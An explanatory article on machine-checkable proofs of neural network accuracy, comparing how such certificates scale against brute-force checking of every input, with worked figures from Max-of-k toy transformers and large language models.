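# Do proofs about neural network behavior get relatively shorter or longer as models grow?

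## What a behavioral certificate is and how its compression is measured

A behavioral certificate is a machine-checkable proof that a particular trained neural network meets a stated bound on its behavior over a stated set of inputs. A typical certificate would prove that the network answers correctly on at least 90% of all the inputs it can receive. Such proofs draw on formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software, and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internal numbers which algorithm it runs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) combined the two in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They reverse-engineered small networks and used what they learned to write accuracy proofs that take far less computation than trying every input.

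The baseline for comparison is trying every input, which is always possible in principle. The computation this takes grows steeply as inputs get longer. A proof that uses the network's structure need not grow as fast, so proofs might get relatively shorter as models grow. They might also get relatively longer, because a larger network may contain more computation that no short argument covers, and a proof that has to work through all of it becomes closer to enumeration. Which is right depends partly on what "shorter" means, since there are at least three ways to measure it and they can give different answers.

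### The networks in question

A token is one item of input, such as a word fragment or a number, taken from a fixed vocabulary of V items. The context length n is the number of tokens the network receives at once, so there are Vⁿ possible full-length inputs. The network's P parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A layer is one stage of the computation. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes the standard design, in which each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers kept for every token. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information from one token to another. A nonlinear unit works on each token separately and applies a function whose graph is not a straight line. The simplest such function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A FLOP is a single floating-point operation,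 roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers.

### From testing to a theorem

People usually measure a network's performance by running it on a sample of inputs and reporting the score. This estimates average performance well but behavior on rare inputs poorly. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Filan that he wants proofs because they cover the edge cases and because they offer a way to grade explanations that is hard to game. If an automated system produces an explanation of a network, people can grade the explanation by how short a proof it supports and how strong a bound that proof gives.

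Deliberately searching for bad inputs goes further than sampling but still bounds the worst case from only one side. As Ladner and Althoff point out, a successful attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but it cannot rule out a worse input. A guarantee requires a certified bound on the worst case. Ladner and Althoff's certificates cover the neighborhood of a single sentence, such as the variants produced by swapping in synonyms, and concern how closely a simplified stand-in matches the original network. Gross and colleagues wanted bounds on a network's performance over its entire input space.

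Their theorem has the form

s̄ = E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b

Here M is the network, t is an input, l is its correct label, and f is a rule that scores the network's output against the label. E is the average over a probability distribution D of labels and inputs, so s̄ is the network's true expected score, and b is the bound the proof gives. If f gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, s̄ is accuracy. Gross and colleagues used accuracy and weighted all inputs equally, but the template works with any formally defined score. A later paper on small language models, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), applies it to loss, a measure of error. Lower loss is better, so the useful bound there is an upper bound instead of a lower bound.

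The choice of input distribution D matters because a model can be 99.9% accurate over all inputs and still fail on every member of a small, dangerous class. The proofs divide the inputs into groups and bound each group separately, so one can reweight the groups to get a bound for a different distribution without a new argument. Gross and colleagues warn that the new bound may be weak if the new distribution puts its weight on inputs for which the proof used little computation.

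### The two parts of a proof

Each proof consists of a general argument and a calculation. The calculation is a program C that takes in a network's weights and returns a number. The general argument, which Gross and colleagues label Q, proves that for any weights, C returns at most the true score of the network with those weights. One then runs C on the actual network and keeps the record of the run. If the output is b, this proves the theorem that the network's true score is at least b.

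*Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides from the Topos Institute, contains the simplest example. The program loops through every possible input, counts how often the network's answer is right, and divides by the number of inputs. This so obviously gives a valid bound that the slides leave the proof as an exercise, and all the work is in running the program.

The same imbalance holds for cleverer proofs. Q is a fixed-size piece of mathematics that applies to every network of the same design, and the weights alone are far longer than any reasonable Q. Gross and colleagues therefore approximate the length of a proof by the length of the record of C. They report this length both as a formula for how it grows with the size of the model and its inputs, and as a count of FLOPs for the networks they trained.

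The count covers only the work of checking a proof. It excludes months spent studying the network and long computer searches for the right way to set the proof up. For example, several of the proofs use singular value decomposition, a standard method for splitting a matrix into simpler pieces, and the count includes only verifying that the pieces have the required form and multiply back to the original matrix. This convention is sensible for asking whether a short proof exists, but it makes the figures a poor guide to how much work a certificate would take to produce.

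How closely a proof's size tracks the time needed to check it depends on the proof system. In conventional network verification, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that pruning unneeded steps cut proof size by 37–82% on average and checking time by 30–88%. Gross and colleagues allow any proof system in which checking time is proportional to proof length. For other systems, they count the record of the check.

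This format allows a certificate to be checked by machine, but no one has yet delivered a complete certificate that can be. Gross told Filan that the general arguments were done with pen and paper, although they could be written in a proof assistant (software that verifies each step of a mathematical argument). The 2024 paper includes those arguments but not the records of the runs. It also leaves for future work the gap between the exact real numbers in the arguments and the rounded numbers that computers use. The authors expect existing techniques to close that gap. None of this seems likely to affect comparisons of length.

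### The extremes and the line between them

Proofs range from the null proof to the brute-force proof. The null proof needs no calculation, because accuracy cannot be lower than 0% and so b = 0 holds for every network. The brute-force proof is the record of running the network on every possible input, or on every item in the dataset if the claim concerns a finite dataset. Its bound is exact (b = s̄), and it is the longest proof anyone would have reason to write.

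A straight line connects the two. Running a perfectly accurate network on half of its inputs and counting the rest as failures proves at least 50% accuracy with half the compute. The same method works for an imperfect network if the proof uses only inputs that the network gets right; the compute spent finding them isn't counted. The bound then rises in proportion to the counted compute until it reaches the true accuracy. Gross described this line to Filan as the baseline for a proof that uses no understanding.

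The line gives weak bounds when a proof must be much shorter than brute force. At a thousandth of the brute-force length, it certifies an accuracy of about 0.1%, which is a vacuous bound, meaning one that gives almost no information. To do better, a proof has to settle many inputs with one calculation. Each group of inputs settled together is called a case, and brute force treats every input as a separate case. Gross first fixed the proof length, for instance at no more than the cube of the vocabulary size, and then looked for the division into cases that captured most of the network's behavior within that limit. On Max-of-k, the toy task of naming the largest of k numbers, the resulting proofs are far above the line.

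### Why unexamined parts count at their worst

On the straight line, every unchecked input counts as a failure, even if the network is right 99.9% of the time. The theorem is about these particular weights, so a proof that doesn't rule out failure on an input hasn't established success there. The same reasoning applies to any component inside the network whose exact effect the proof omits to save length.

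Suppose a network scores each possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score. For some case, the examined part of the computation puts the right answer 3 points ahead. The argument that takes the least compute shows only that the unexamined part can move this gap by at most 4 points. The proof must then count the whole case as wrong, even if the unexamined part moves the gap by less than 0.1 on every real input. Finding that out would require running those inputs, which the proof is meant to avoid.

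Gross and colleagues relate this to ablation, a common way for interpretability researchers to test an explanation. Researchers overwrite the parts of the network that the explanation treats as unimportant, often with zeros, and check whether the network still works. In a proof, the overwritten parts instead take whatever values hurt performance most, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. An explanation that easily passes the ordinary test can still fail under pessimal ablation.

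So a low b may mean that the network is bad or that the proof about a good network is loose. Gross and colleagues therefore report tightness, the proven bound divided by the true value. A tightness of 1 means that the bound equals the true value. A loose bound can be tightened by examining more, which lengthens the proof, or by showing why the skipped parts cannot combine to produce the worst case. The second is hard when the skipped parts have no known pattern, a problem called structureless noise.

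### Three measures of compression

"Does compression improve with scale?" combines three separate questions. Let L be the length of a certificate and L₀ the length of the brute-force proof about the same network and inputs.

Let L be the length of the certificate and L₀ the length of a proof by enumeration, both in FLOPs. We can ask whether the compression ratio, L₀/L, rises as models grow, or whether the relative length, log L / log L₀, falls. A relative length of 1 means that the certificate is no better than enumeration. We can also limit the certificate to a given length, such as a fixed number of FLOPs per parameter, and ask whether the bound stays as tight as the network grows.

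An invented example shows how the three differ. A small network has 10⁴ parameters and one certificate, while a large network has 10⁶ parameters and a choice of two certificates.

| Certificate | Brute-force length | Certificate length | Compression ratio | Relative length | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 10¹² | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Large network, long certificate | 10²⁰ | 10¹² | 10⁸ | 0.60 | 0.95 |
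| Large network, short certificate | 10²⁰ | 10⁸ | 10¹² | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The long certificate's compression ratio is a hundred times better than that of the small network's certificate, but its relative length is worse. The short certificate improves on both measures but proves less than a third of the true accuracy. At the same 100 FLOPs per parameter, tightness falls from 0.95 for the small network to 0.30 for the large one. Reporting only one column could therefore make the results for these two networks look either encouraging or bleak.

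The compression ratio is the easiest of the three to satisfy. If r is the relative length, the ratio equals L₀ raised to the power 1 − r, so it grows with the brute-force length L₀ whenever r is fixed below 1. With r = 0.9, raising L₀ from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOPs increases the ratio from 100 to 10,000, even though the certificate grows from 10¹⁸ to 10³⁶ FLOPs. Relative length is the more demanding test, but neither measure is meaningful without tightness, because the null proof is the shortest of all and proves nothing.

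### Compressing the proof is different from compressing the weights

A network whose weights have a short description may still need a long certificate. Much work on explanation measures description length. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), for example, treats shorter descriptions as better explanations, but notes that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing power. Proof length avoids that assumption because it counts every step of the run.

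The brute-force program is a loop of a few lines, about as short as a program gets, but its record is the longest of all. Gross stressed to Filan that the thing to compress is this record, the trace of running the network on every data point. Filan objected that the proofs seem to work by replacing the network with something smaller, which looks like compressing the model after all. Gross answered that if someone makes a network much wider and then trains it so that few of its units are active at a time, the network takes more space to write down but requires less work on each input.

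Suppose a layer feeds 1,000 numbers into 1,000 units, so it has a million weights and needs about a million multiplications per token. If 20,000 units replace these, with only 50 active on any one token, the weights grow to 20 million but the active units need just 50,000 multiplications. The proof gets this saving only if it can establish with little computation that the other 19,950 units are off or do not matter. Running all of them to find out would take 20 million multiplications and cancel the saving. *Interactions between crosscoder features* deals with a related problem by including the list of active components in the proof as a given and checking only that the list reproduces the input closely enough.

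A proof can be shorter or longer than a network's parameter count suggests. A model with ten times the weights may need a certificate much less than ten times as long, if most of the added weights are idle on any one input. A network whose weights all come from a short random seed can be described in a few bytes, but probably nothing in its behavior would let a proof treat two inputs as one case.

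## How fast brute-force checking grows

The brute-force length L₀ is the number of possible inputs times the computation needed to run the network on each. Nearly all of these inputs are the Vⁿ full-length ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there is only about one shorter input for every 50,000 full-length ones.

Running the network costs roughly 2P FLOPs per token, because each weight normally takes part in one multiplication and one addition. An input of n tokens therefore costs about 2Pn, and the whole enumeration costs

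L₀ ≈ 2Pn · Vⁿ

Gross pointed out to Filan that adding one token of context multiplies the length of a brute-force proof by the vocabulary size. A tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the length only by ten.

For Max-of-k, Gross and colleagues give the growth of the brute-force proof as vᵏ⁺¹kd, where v is the vocabulary size, k the number of tokens and d the network's width (how many numbers it keeps for each token). This grows at the same rate as 2PnVⁿ, with the extra factor of v coming from the parameter count P, which is roughly proportional to v times d in their network. The formula is less reliable for absolute counts, which can be off by a factor of about a hundred. For k = 4, they estimate 2⁴⁷ FLOPs, while 2PnVⁿ gives about 2⁴⁰ for a network with its 8,300 or so weights.

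It also leaves out the compute needed for attention. In the standard design, the network compares each token with all the earlier ones, so this work grows with n² instead of n. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on two open-weight language models, calls attention the dominant bottleneck at extreme context lengths. But attention only adds another factor of n, which is tiny next to Vⁿ.

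There is also an error in the other direction, because in most language models the results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so inputs with the same beginning can share the computation for it. DeepSeek-AI already stores and reuses such results when users send overlapping requests. Enumerating inputs this way would remove nearly all of the factor n, but the factor Vⁿ would remain.

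### The parameter count cancels

Now take a model-sized proof that costs c FLOPs per parameter, or cP in total. Its compression ratio is

L₀ / (cP) ≈ (2/c) · n · Vⁿ

and P has dropped out. It is tempting to explain the gap by saying that input spaces grow quickly while networks grow slowly. The second half of that explanation does no work here. Brute force has to run the network, so a larger network makes enumeration more expensive in the same proportion as it makes the certificate more expensive. A model with a hundred times the parameters and the same vocabulary and context length has exactly the same compression ratio. Its relative length is slightly worse, because the extra parameters add the same amount to both logarithms and push the fraction toward 1.

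The gap therefore comes mostly from the context length n, and less from the vocabulary size V. Doubling n squares the number of possible inputs, V^n, while doubling V multiplies it by 2^n.

The cancellation is exact only if every token uses every weight. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights and runs only a few of them on each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of DeepSeek-AI's two models, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion per token. Mistral (2026) lists 52 billion of 1.05 trillion for Mistral Large 4. Brute-force checking uses only the active weights, as Gross noted to Filan about an earlier DeepSeek model, whereas a certificate about the whole network may have to read all of them. Reading all of them would lower the compression ratio by a factor of about 33 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 20 for Mistral Large 4.

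### Context length in bits

For real language models, Vⁿ is unwieldy to write out in full, so it is easier to use base-2 logarithms. An input of n tokens carries n · log₂V bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of possible inputs.

GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) both have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, or about 15.6 bits per token. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a vocabulary of 128,000 and a context length of one million tokens, so a full-length input is about 17 million bits. The last column below shows the relative length of a certificate that requires P³ FLOPs, far more than a model-sized proof requires.

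| Model | Parameters | Context length | Bits of input | log₂P | Relative length of a P³ proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 1,024 | 16,000 | 30 | 0.006 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 2,048 | 32,000 | 37 | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 1 million | 17 million | 41 | 0.000007 |

GPT-3 has 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, which adds 7 bits to the computation needed for brute-force checking, where each bit doubles the computation. Its longer context adds 16,000 bits. Between GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger parameter count adds about 3 bits and the longer inputs add nearly 17 million. DeepSeek-AI redesigned attention so that, at the full context length, the model needs only 27% of its predecessor's computation per token, but this removes only 2 bits out of 17 million from the computation needed to check every input.

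Checking every possible input is impractical even when inputs are very short. By the figures that Gross and colleagues use, training GPT-3 took about 2⁷⁸ FLOPs. Running GPT-3 on every possible two-token input would take less than 1% of that compute, but running it on every three-token input would take more than 400 times the training compute.

### Proofs that cost more than the model's size

A proof whose length is proportional to P is close to the best anyone could hope for. If the certificate costs Pᵃ FLOPs instead, the compression ratio becomes

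2n · Vⁿ · P¹⁻ᵃ

For any a above 1, the parameter count no longer cancels, so proofs of this kind would get relatively longer if developers made their networks larger without changing the vocabulary or context length.

A small increase in context can offset a large increase in parameters. With a = 3 and GPT-2's vocabulary, one extra token of context multiplies the ratio by about 50,000. That offsets a 224-fold increase in parameters, since 224² is about 50,000. One extra token would therefore have been enough to offset the growth in parameters from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and GPT-3's context is 1,024 tokens longer. For any fixed power a, the certificate becomes shorter relative to brute-force checking as n grows, as long as P doesn't grow exponentially with n.

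The certificate moves back toward enumeration only if its number of cases grows exponentially. If the proof distinguishes B kinds of token at each of n positions, it has Bⁿ cases, each requiring about as much computation as one run of the network. As n grows, the relative length then approaches the constant log B / log V.

If every token in GPT-2's vocabulary had a twin that the network treated identically, such as the same word with a capital letter, merging the twins would halve the number of options at each position. Over 1,024 tokens, this would shorten the proof by a factor of 2¹⁰²⁴. On a logarithmic scale, however, its relative length would still be 0.94, and the remaining proof, with a length of about 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰, would be far too long to run. Gross told Filan that he would expect this simple kind of merging to work on frontier models without making the bound vacuous, but that most existing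 interpretations more complicated than this would ruin the bound.

Gross and colleagues had to avoid this problem even in Max-of-k. One of their proofs checks only sequences with at most three distinct tokens: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most V³ ways to choose these three, but up to 3ⁿ⁻¹ ways to arrange them in the earlier positions. Checking every arrangement would have made the proof exponential in n. Instead, they count the copies of the third token and assume the worst possible order, which leaves about nV³ cases but gives a looser bound.

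The number of cases can also grow with the size of the network. If a proof treats every on-off pattern of u nonlinear units separately, it may need 2ᵘ cases, and then no fixed power of P describes how much computation it takes.

### A finite dataset

People often want to prove a claim about a particular body of text, such as a model's average loss on its training data. The brute-force proof is then much shorter. It runs the network once over each of the dataset's N tokens, which takes about 2PN operations, so its length grows linearly with P and N rather than exponentially.

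Gross gave Filan a target for certificates of this kind: the parameter count plus the number of data points, as opposed to the two multiplied together. A proof of that length goes over the parameters once and over the data once. Filan remarked that to do better, one would have to know in advance that some of the material didn't need looking at. Counting data in tokens, and one FLOP for each parameter and token read, the compression ratio is

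2PN / (P + N)

This ratio is the harmonic mean of P and N, so it lies between the smaller of the two and twice the smaller. If the dataset stays fixed while the model grows, the ratio levels off near 2N, so once the parameters far outnumber the tokens, making the model larger gives no further compression. If the data grow in proportion to the parameters, the ratio grows in proportion to P.

Gross and Filan both recalled a rule that developers should scale data and parameters roughly together. DeepSeek-AI's two models don't follow it. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the smaller model, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, while V4-Pro has more than five times as many parameters and trained on 33 trillion. The leveling-off is still some way off, because even V4-Pro has about 20 training tokens per parameter. If brute force uses only the active weights (13 billion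 per token in V4-Flash), the compression ratio of an ideal P + N proof rises from about 26 billion for V4-Flash to about 93 billion for V4-Pro.

Those reductions are enormous, but the relative length only falls from 0.56 to 0.55. When P and N are of similar size, their product has about twice as many digits as their sum, so the relative length stays near one half however large the model gets. For claims about all possible inputs, the relative length can fall toward zero.

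The exponent a also matters far more with a finite dataset. Running DeepSeek-V4-Pro over its 33 trillion training tokens would take about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, ignoring attention. A certificate of length P² would take 2.6 × 10²⁴, about a fifth less. A certificate of length P³, which looked negligible in the table, is useless here because it would be around a trillion times longer than running the model on the data. Proofs about language models on real text are measured against this much lower baseline, including one that Gross described to Filan, whose compute grows with the square of the number of features (internal directions that researchers take to represent single properties of the input).

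### Which claims the exponential applies to

The two baselines differ because a longer context increases the number of possible inputs without adding data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training data would make 33 million (about 2^25) documents of a million tokens each, while the model can receive about 2^(17 million) different inputs of that length. If its context length doubled, the same data would make half as many full-length documents, but the number of possible inputs would be squared.

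The exponential argument thus applies only to claims about all possible inputs, or about all members of a set that grows exponentially with input length. The set of plausible texts probably grows this way. If a writer had on average four plausible choices for each token, there would be 4ⁿ plausible texts of n tokens, or about 2²⁰⁰⁰ at GPT-2's context length. But a theorem needs an exact definition of the set it covers, and no one has an exact definition of plausible text.

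Gross suggested to Filan using a larger set that is easy to define and contains the texts of interest. For example, one could take all sequences up to a certain length and have a second model classify each output as harmful or harmless. This keeps the exponential gap and covers inputs that no dataset contains, including rare ones that trigger bad behavior.

Average accuracy over all possible inputs is a nearly worthless measure of how a model handles real text. If each token has four plausible choices, about one in 2¹⁴'⁰⁰⁰ of GPT-2's possible inputs is plausible text, and the rest are gibberish. A model could be 99.9999% accurate over all sequences and still fail on every plausible text. To guarantee anything about real text, a certificate would have to rule out all failures or limit them to a tiny number of inputs.

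## Enlarging the input space of a toy transformer

In Max-of-k, every possible input has a correct answer, the largest of its k numbers, so it is sensible to prove bounds on average accuracy over all inputs. The task also allows a direct test of the exponential argument. Gross and colleagues kept their networks almost the same size, lengthened the input from 4 numbers to 20, and recorded how long the proofs were and how much accuracy they guaranteed.

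### What the networks learn

The networks are transformers, the standard design of current language models, with only one layer. The layer has no nonlinear units and one attention head, so it moves information between tokens in only one pattern. The vocabulary is the whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the width is 32. The network reads k numbers and, at the last position, scores each of the 64 possible answers. It outputs the answer with the highest score.

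For k = 4, Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training examples. Each network trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones. Average accuracy over all 16.8 million was 99.92%. They then trained 151 more networks in each of four larger settings: k = 5, 10 and 20 with the same vocabulary, and k = 10 with a vocabulary of 128.

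The researchers studied one of the k = 4 networks closely and used summary statistics to check that the other 150 work the same way. The network works in two steps. First, the last position attends to all the numbers in the sequence, but much more to larger ones. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24 on average. The network turns these scores into shares of attention by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so each increase of 1 multiplies a number's share by about 3.4. Second, the network copies the number it attends to by raising the score of the matching answer.

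In the sequence 20, 50, 47, 31, at the average rate, 50 gets about 98% of the attention, 47 gets about 2%, and the other two get almost none. Copying then puts 50 well ahead of the other answers.

Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only around 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of such small numbers. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues deleted the part of attention that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The last number also affects the scores without going through attention, but this effect is small.

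### Why three distinct numbers are enough

The brute-force proof uses none of this. The next proof, which Gross and colleagues call cubic because its length grows with V³, starts by splitting the network into separate paths. With only one layer and no nonlinear units, the weights multiply out into three tables of 64 by 64 entries:

- the attention that each possible last number gives to each other number;
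- the effect on every answer's score of attending to a given number;
- the direct effect of the last number on every answer's score.

Two smaller tables cover the effects of position. A longer sequence adds a few entries to these tables but doesn't change the size of the three main ones.

For a given sequence, let w be a wrong answer. Leaving position aside for the moment, the lead of w over the right answer is

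lead(w) = D(q, w) + Σᵢ αᵢ C(tᵢ, w)

Here q is the last number, tᵢ is the number in position i, and αᵢ is the share of attention it gets. C and D are the entries for w in the copying table and the direct table, each minus the same table's entry for the right answer. The network is right if the lead is negative for every w.

The proof has to account for how the model divides its attention among the numbers. The sum is a weighted average, so it is at its worst when all the weight falls on the worst item. A bound on the lead that assumed this worst case would give all the attention to the most harmful number and none to the largest, and the proven accuracy would be 0%.

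Gross and colleagues do this by replacing numbers two at a time. Suppose two positions before the last hold different numbers, x and y, both smaller than the largest. One can change the y to a second x, or the x to a second y. They prove that if one of these changes raises the lead of w, the other lowers it, so the mixed sequence is never worse than both of the purer ones. Repeating the step leaves at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. If the network is right on every pure sequence made this way from a mixed sequence, it is right on the mixed sequence too.

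Order still matters slightly, because some positions get a little more attention than others. A similar argument about swapping positions shows that in the worst order, the copies of the third number fill either the most attended positions or the least attended ones, so the proof checks those two orders. It assumes the worst value across all positions for the small effect that position has on the scores themselves.

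The large saving comes when the proof counts sequences. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 31, and the three earlier positions hold one 50 and two smaller numbers. The proof checks each of the 50 smaller numbers by putting it in both remaining positions. If 48 of them pass, the proof certifies every sequence of this type whose two smaller numbers are among those 48, which is 3 × 48² = 6,912 sequences. With k = 20, there would be one 50 and eighteen smaller numbers, and if 48 of the 50 checks passed again, the proof would certify 19 × 48¹⁸ sequences, or about 3.5 × 10³¹. It gets this total by multiplication, without listing the sequences.

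The algorithm goes through about 180,000 cases at k = 4 and 1.6 million at k = 20, where there are about 10³⁶ possible sequences. Once the tables are computed, the work on each case grows in proportion to k, so the length of the whole proof grows as V³k².

At k = 4, the cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ FLOPs and certifies an average accuracy of 95.3%. With the same compute, brute force could check at most about 500 of the 16.8 million sequences.

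The missing 4.6 percentage points come from worst-case assumptions in the proof. It uses the worst wrong answer for each part of the calculation separately, although a single wrong answer would have to win overall. It also rejects every sequence containing a number that fails when repeated. In the sequence 49, 49, 50, 31, the number 50 gets about 63% of the attention, compared with about 77% in 49, 12, 50, 31. If the first sequence fails, the proof counts the second as a failure too, even if the network gets it right.

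### Saving more and proving less

A proof with complexity below V³ cannot consider every combination of largest, last and third number. Gross and colleagues combined different ways of avoiding this to build 100 sub-cubic proof strategies. The cubic and brute-force proofs bring the total to 102.

The first shortcut is to stop distinguishing between numbers that are well below the largest. In the network studied most closely, attending fully to the largest number typically puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead of any other, while attending fully to a smaller number would typically push a wrong answer ahead by up to about 43 points. A number just one below the largest gets about a third as much attention as the largest, so its push is roughly 13 points and which number it is matters a great deal. At three below, the push is about 1.1 points, and at four below, about 0.3.

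The proof therefore picks a gap g for each combination of largest number, last number and count of smaller numbers. It treats all numbers at least g below the largest as one group, and assumes the group draws as much attention as any member could and does as much harm as any member could. It counts sequences with a smaller number inside the gap as failures. The gaps are usually between 1 and 5, and they exclude about 6.9% of sequences for that network. A naive search for the best gaps would take longer than brute force, but the proof only needs to store the chosen gaps and check that they work.

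This reduces the number of cases to about V²k. Some of the remaining steps would still take V³ operations, such as adding the direct effect of each last number to the copying effect of each largest number for every possible answer. The sub-cubic proofs instead bound these effects separately and add the worst values.

Bounding two effects separately can give a very loose bound when they cancel. Suppose both depend on the same number, and they are 10 and −10 for one value of it and −10 and 10 for another. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −20. If one effect varies little with anything besides that number, the proof can average it over everything else, add this average to the other effect before taking the minimum, and bound the small remainder separately. Here this gives the true minimum of 0. Gross and colleagues call this the mean+diff trick. At k = 4, the best-performing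 sub-cubic strategy in their main results certifies 70.2% on average with the trick and 34.9% without it.

Another group of strategies avoids computing the full attention table. The table's rows are nearly the same because the attention a number gets depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on which number comes last. When Gross and colleagues split the table into simple patterns by singular value decomposition, the strongest was about 620 times as strong as the next. A proof can therefore compute that one pattern exactly and put a worst-case bound on the rest. Networks whose tables are closer to a single pattern tend to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same length. For one of these strategies at k = 4, this closeness accounts for about 41% of the variation in tightness.

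Approximating the attention table in this way lowers the certified accuracy from 70.2% to 67.5%, and approximating the direct table as well lowers it to 61.0%. Handling both tables with work that grows only as Vd, in proportion to the number of weights that translate between tokens and the network's internal numbers, gives a bound of 28.3%. Some cruder ways of bounding the leftovers give a vacuous bound.

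None of these versions is a model-sized proof of the whole network, because Gross and colleagues found no comparable shortcut for the copying table. Every sub-cubic proof has to multiply out that table, which takes work that grows as V²d. At k = 4, the non-vacuous sub-cubic proofs take at least about 2²¹ FLOPs for a network with about 2¹³ parameters, or roughly 250 FLOPs per parameter. Better asymptotic scaling also saves little on networks this small. V is only twice d, so replacing V²d with Vd² halves one term in the total, and the extra bookkeeping can cancel the gain.

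*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, which funded the project, calls the plot of proof length against tightness the most interesting result. At k = 4, moving from brute force to the cubic proof shortens the proof by a factor of about four million and loosens the bound by under 5 percentage points. Moving from the cubic proof to the best-performing sub-cubic proof shortens it by a further factor of about 16 and loosens the bound by another 25 points.

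### From 4 numbers to 20

The general arguments apply unchanged to the networks trained on longer sequences, so only the calculation is new. The table gives FLOPs rounded to the nearest power of 2 and bounds averaged over the 151 networks in each setting. The compression ratio and relative length are for the cubic proof.

| k | Parameters | Brute force | Cubic proof | Compression ratio | Relative length | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound |
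|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8,320 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 2²² | 0.53 | 0.953 | 0.702 |
| 5 | 8,352 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 2²⁸ | 0.48 | 0.941 | 0.705 |
| 10 | 8,512 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 2⁵⁸ | 0.33 | 0.914 | 0.674 |
| 20 | 8,832 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 2¹¹⁹ | 0.20 | 0.884 | 0.561 |

Between k = 4 and k = 20, the brute-force proof becomes 2¹⁰¹ times longer while the cubic proof becomes about 16 times longer. Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force at k = 20 would take about 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof ran in under two minutes.

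These brute-force figures may be too high, but that matters little here. An earlier write-up by Gross and colleagues gives a brute-force figure of 2⁴⁰ for k = 4. If we count two FLOPs per parameter and token throughout, the compression ratio would rise from 2¹⁵ to about 2¹⁰⁹, and the relative length would fall from 0.63 to 0.21.

Beyond k = 4, brute force required too much compute, so Gross and colleagues estimated the networks' true accuracy by sampling. The estimates are all at least 99.5%, so each bound in the table is close to its tightness, which is the bound divided by the true accuracy. The bounds come from the proofs and do not depend on the sampling.

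Both measures of length improve sharply, but the bound gets looser when length is limited. Suppose a certificate may use at most 2²⁵ FLOPs, or about 4,000 per parameter. At k = 4, the cubic proof fits within this limit and certifies 95.3%. At k = 20, the cubic proof exceeds the limit by a factor of 16, and the best-performing sub-cubic proof in the table certifies only 56.1%. A shortened cubic proof might do better by checking only the sequences in which the largest number appears once, about 85% of those of length 20, and leaving the rest unchecked.

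### Why the bounds change with k

Near ties probably explain much of the loss. Numbers just below the largest are hardest for the proofs to handle, and they are more common in longer sequences. The chance that a random sequence of length k contains no number exactly one below its largest is almost exactly (63/64)ᵏ. About 6% of sequences contain such a number at k = 4, compared with 27% at k = 20. A sub-cubic proof that used a gap of 3 throughout would have to exclude 12% of sequences at k = 4 and 47% at k = 20.

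The cubic proof must also handle pure sequences with up to eighteen copies of the runner-up and only one copy of the largest number. If attention rose by a factor of 3.4 per step, as it does at k = 4, eighteen 49s would leave a single 50 with only about 16% of the attention. The network would almost certainly answer 49, and the proof would have to reject most of the 27% of sequences that contain a number one below the largest. The actual bound of 88.4% is too high for this to happen often, so the networks trained at k = 20 must favor larger numbers more sharply than those trained at k = 4.

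This sharper attention may also explain why some of the weaker proofs improve at first as the input gets longer:

| Sub-cubic strategy | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-performing | 0.702 | 0.705 | 0.674 | 0.561 |
| Same, without mean+diff | 0.349 | 0.405 | 0.539 | 0.486 |
| Attention and direct tables approximated | 0.610 | 0.628 | 0.625 | 0.526 |
| Same two tables, work growing as Vd | 0.283 | 0.335 | 0.390 | 0.321 |

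A network that gives the largest number a bigger share of its attention can tolerate more looseness in a crude bound. By k = 20, near ties seem to outweigh this advantage, and all four strategies do worse than at k = 10. Gross and colleagues do not explain the pattern, and they did not train networks at lengths between 10 and 20 to show where the trend reverses.

The mean+diff trick also helps less as k grows. It doubles the bound at k = 4 but adds only about 7 percentage points at k = 20. So the ranking of proof strategies at one input length is a poor predictor of how much each will gain or lose at another.

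### A larger vocabulary

Only one of the comparisons changes the parameter count much. At k = 10, doubling the vocabulary from 64 to 128 raises the count from 8,512 to 12,608. The brute-force proof grows from 2⁸⁶ to 2⁹⁶ FLOPs, and the cubic proof grows from 2²⁸ to 2³¹, the eightfold increase expected from V³.

The compression ratio improves from 2⁵⁸ to 2⁶⁵, but the relative length stays at about 0.32 or 0.33. At this input length, each doubling of the vocabulary adds about 3 bits to the cubic proof and 10 or 11 bits to brute force, which is close to the existing ratio between them. Doubling the input length from 10 to 20 adds 1 bit to the proof and 62 to brute force.

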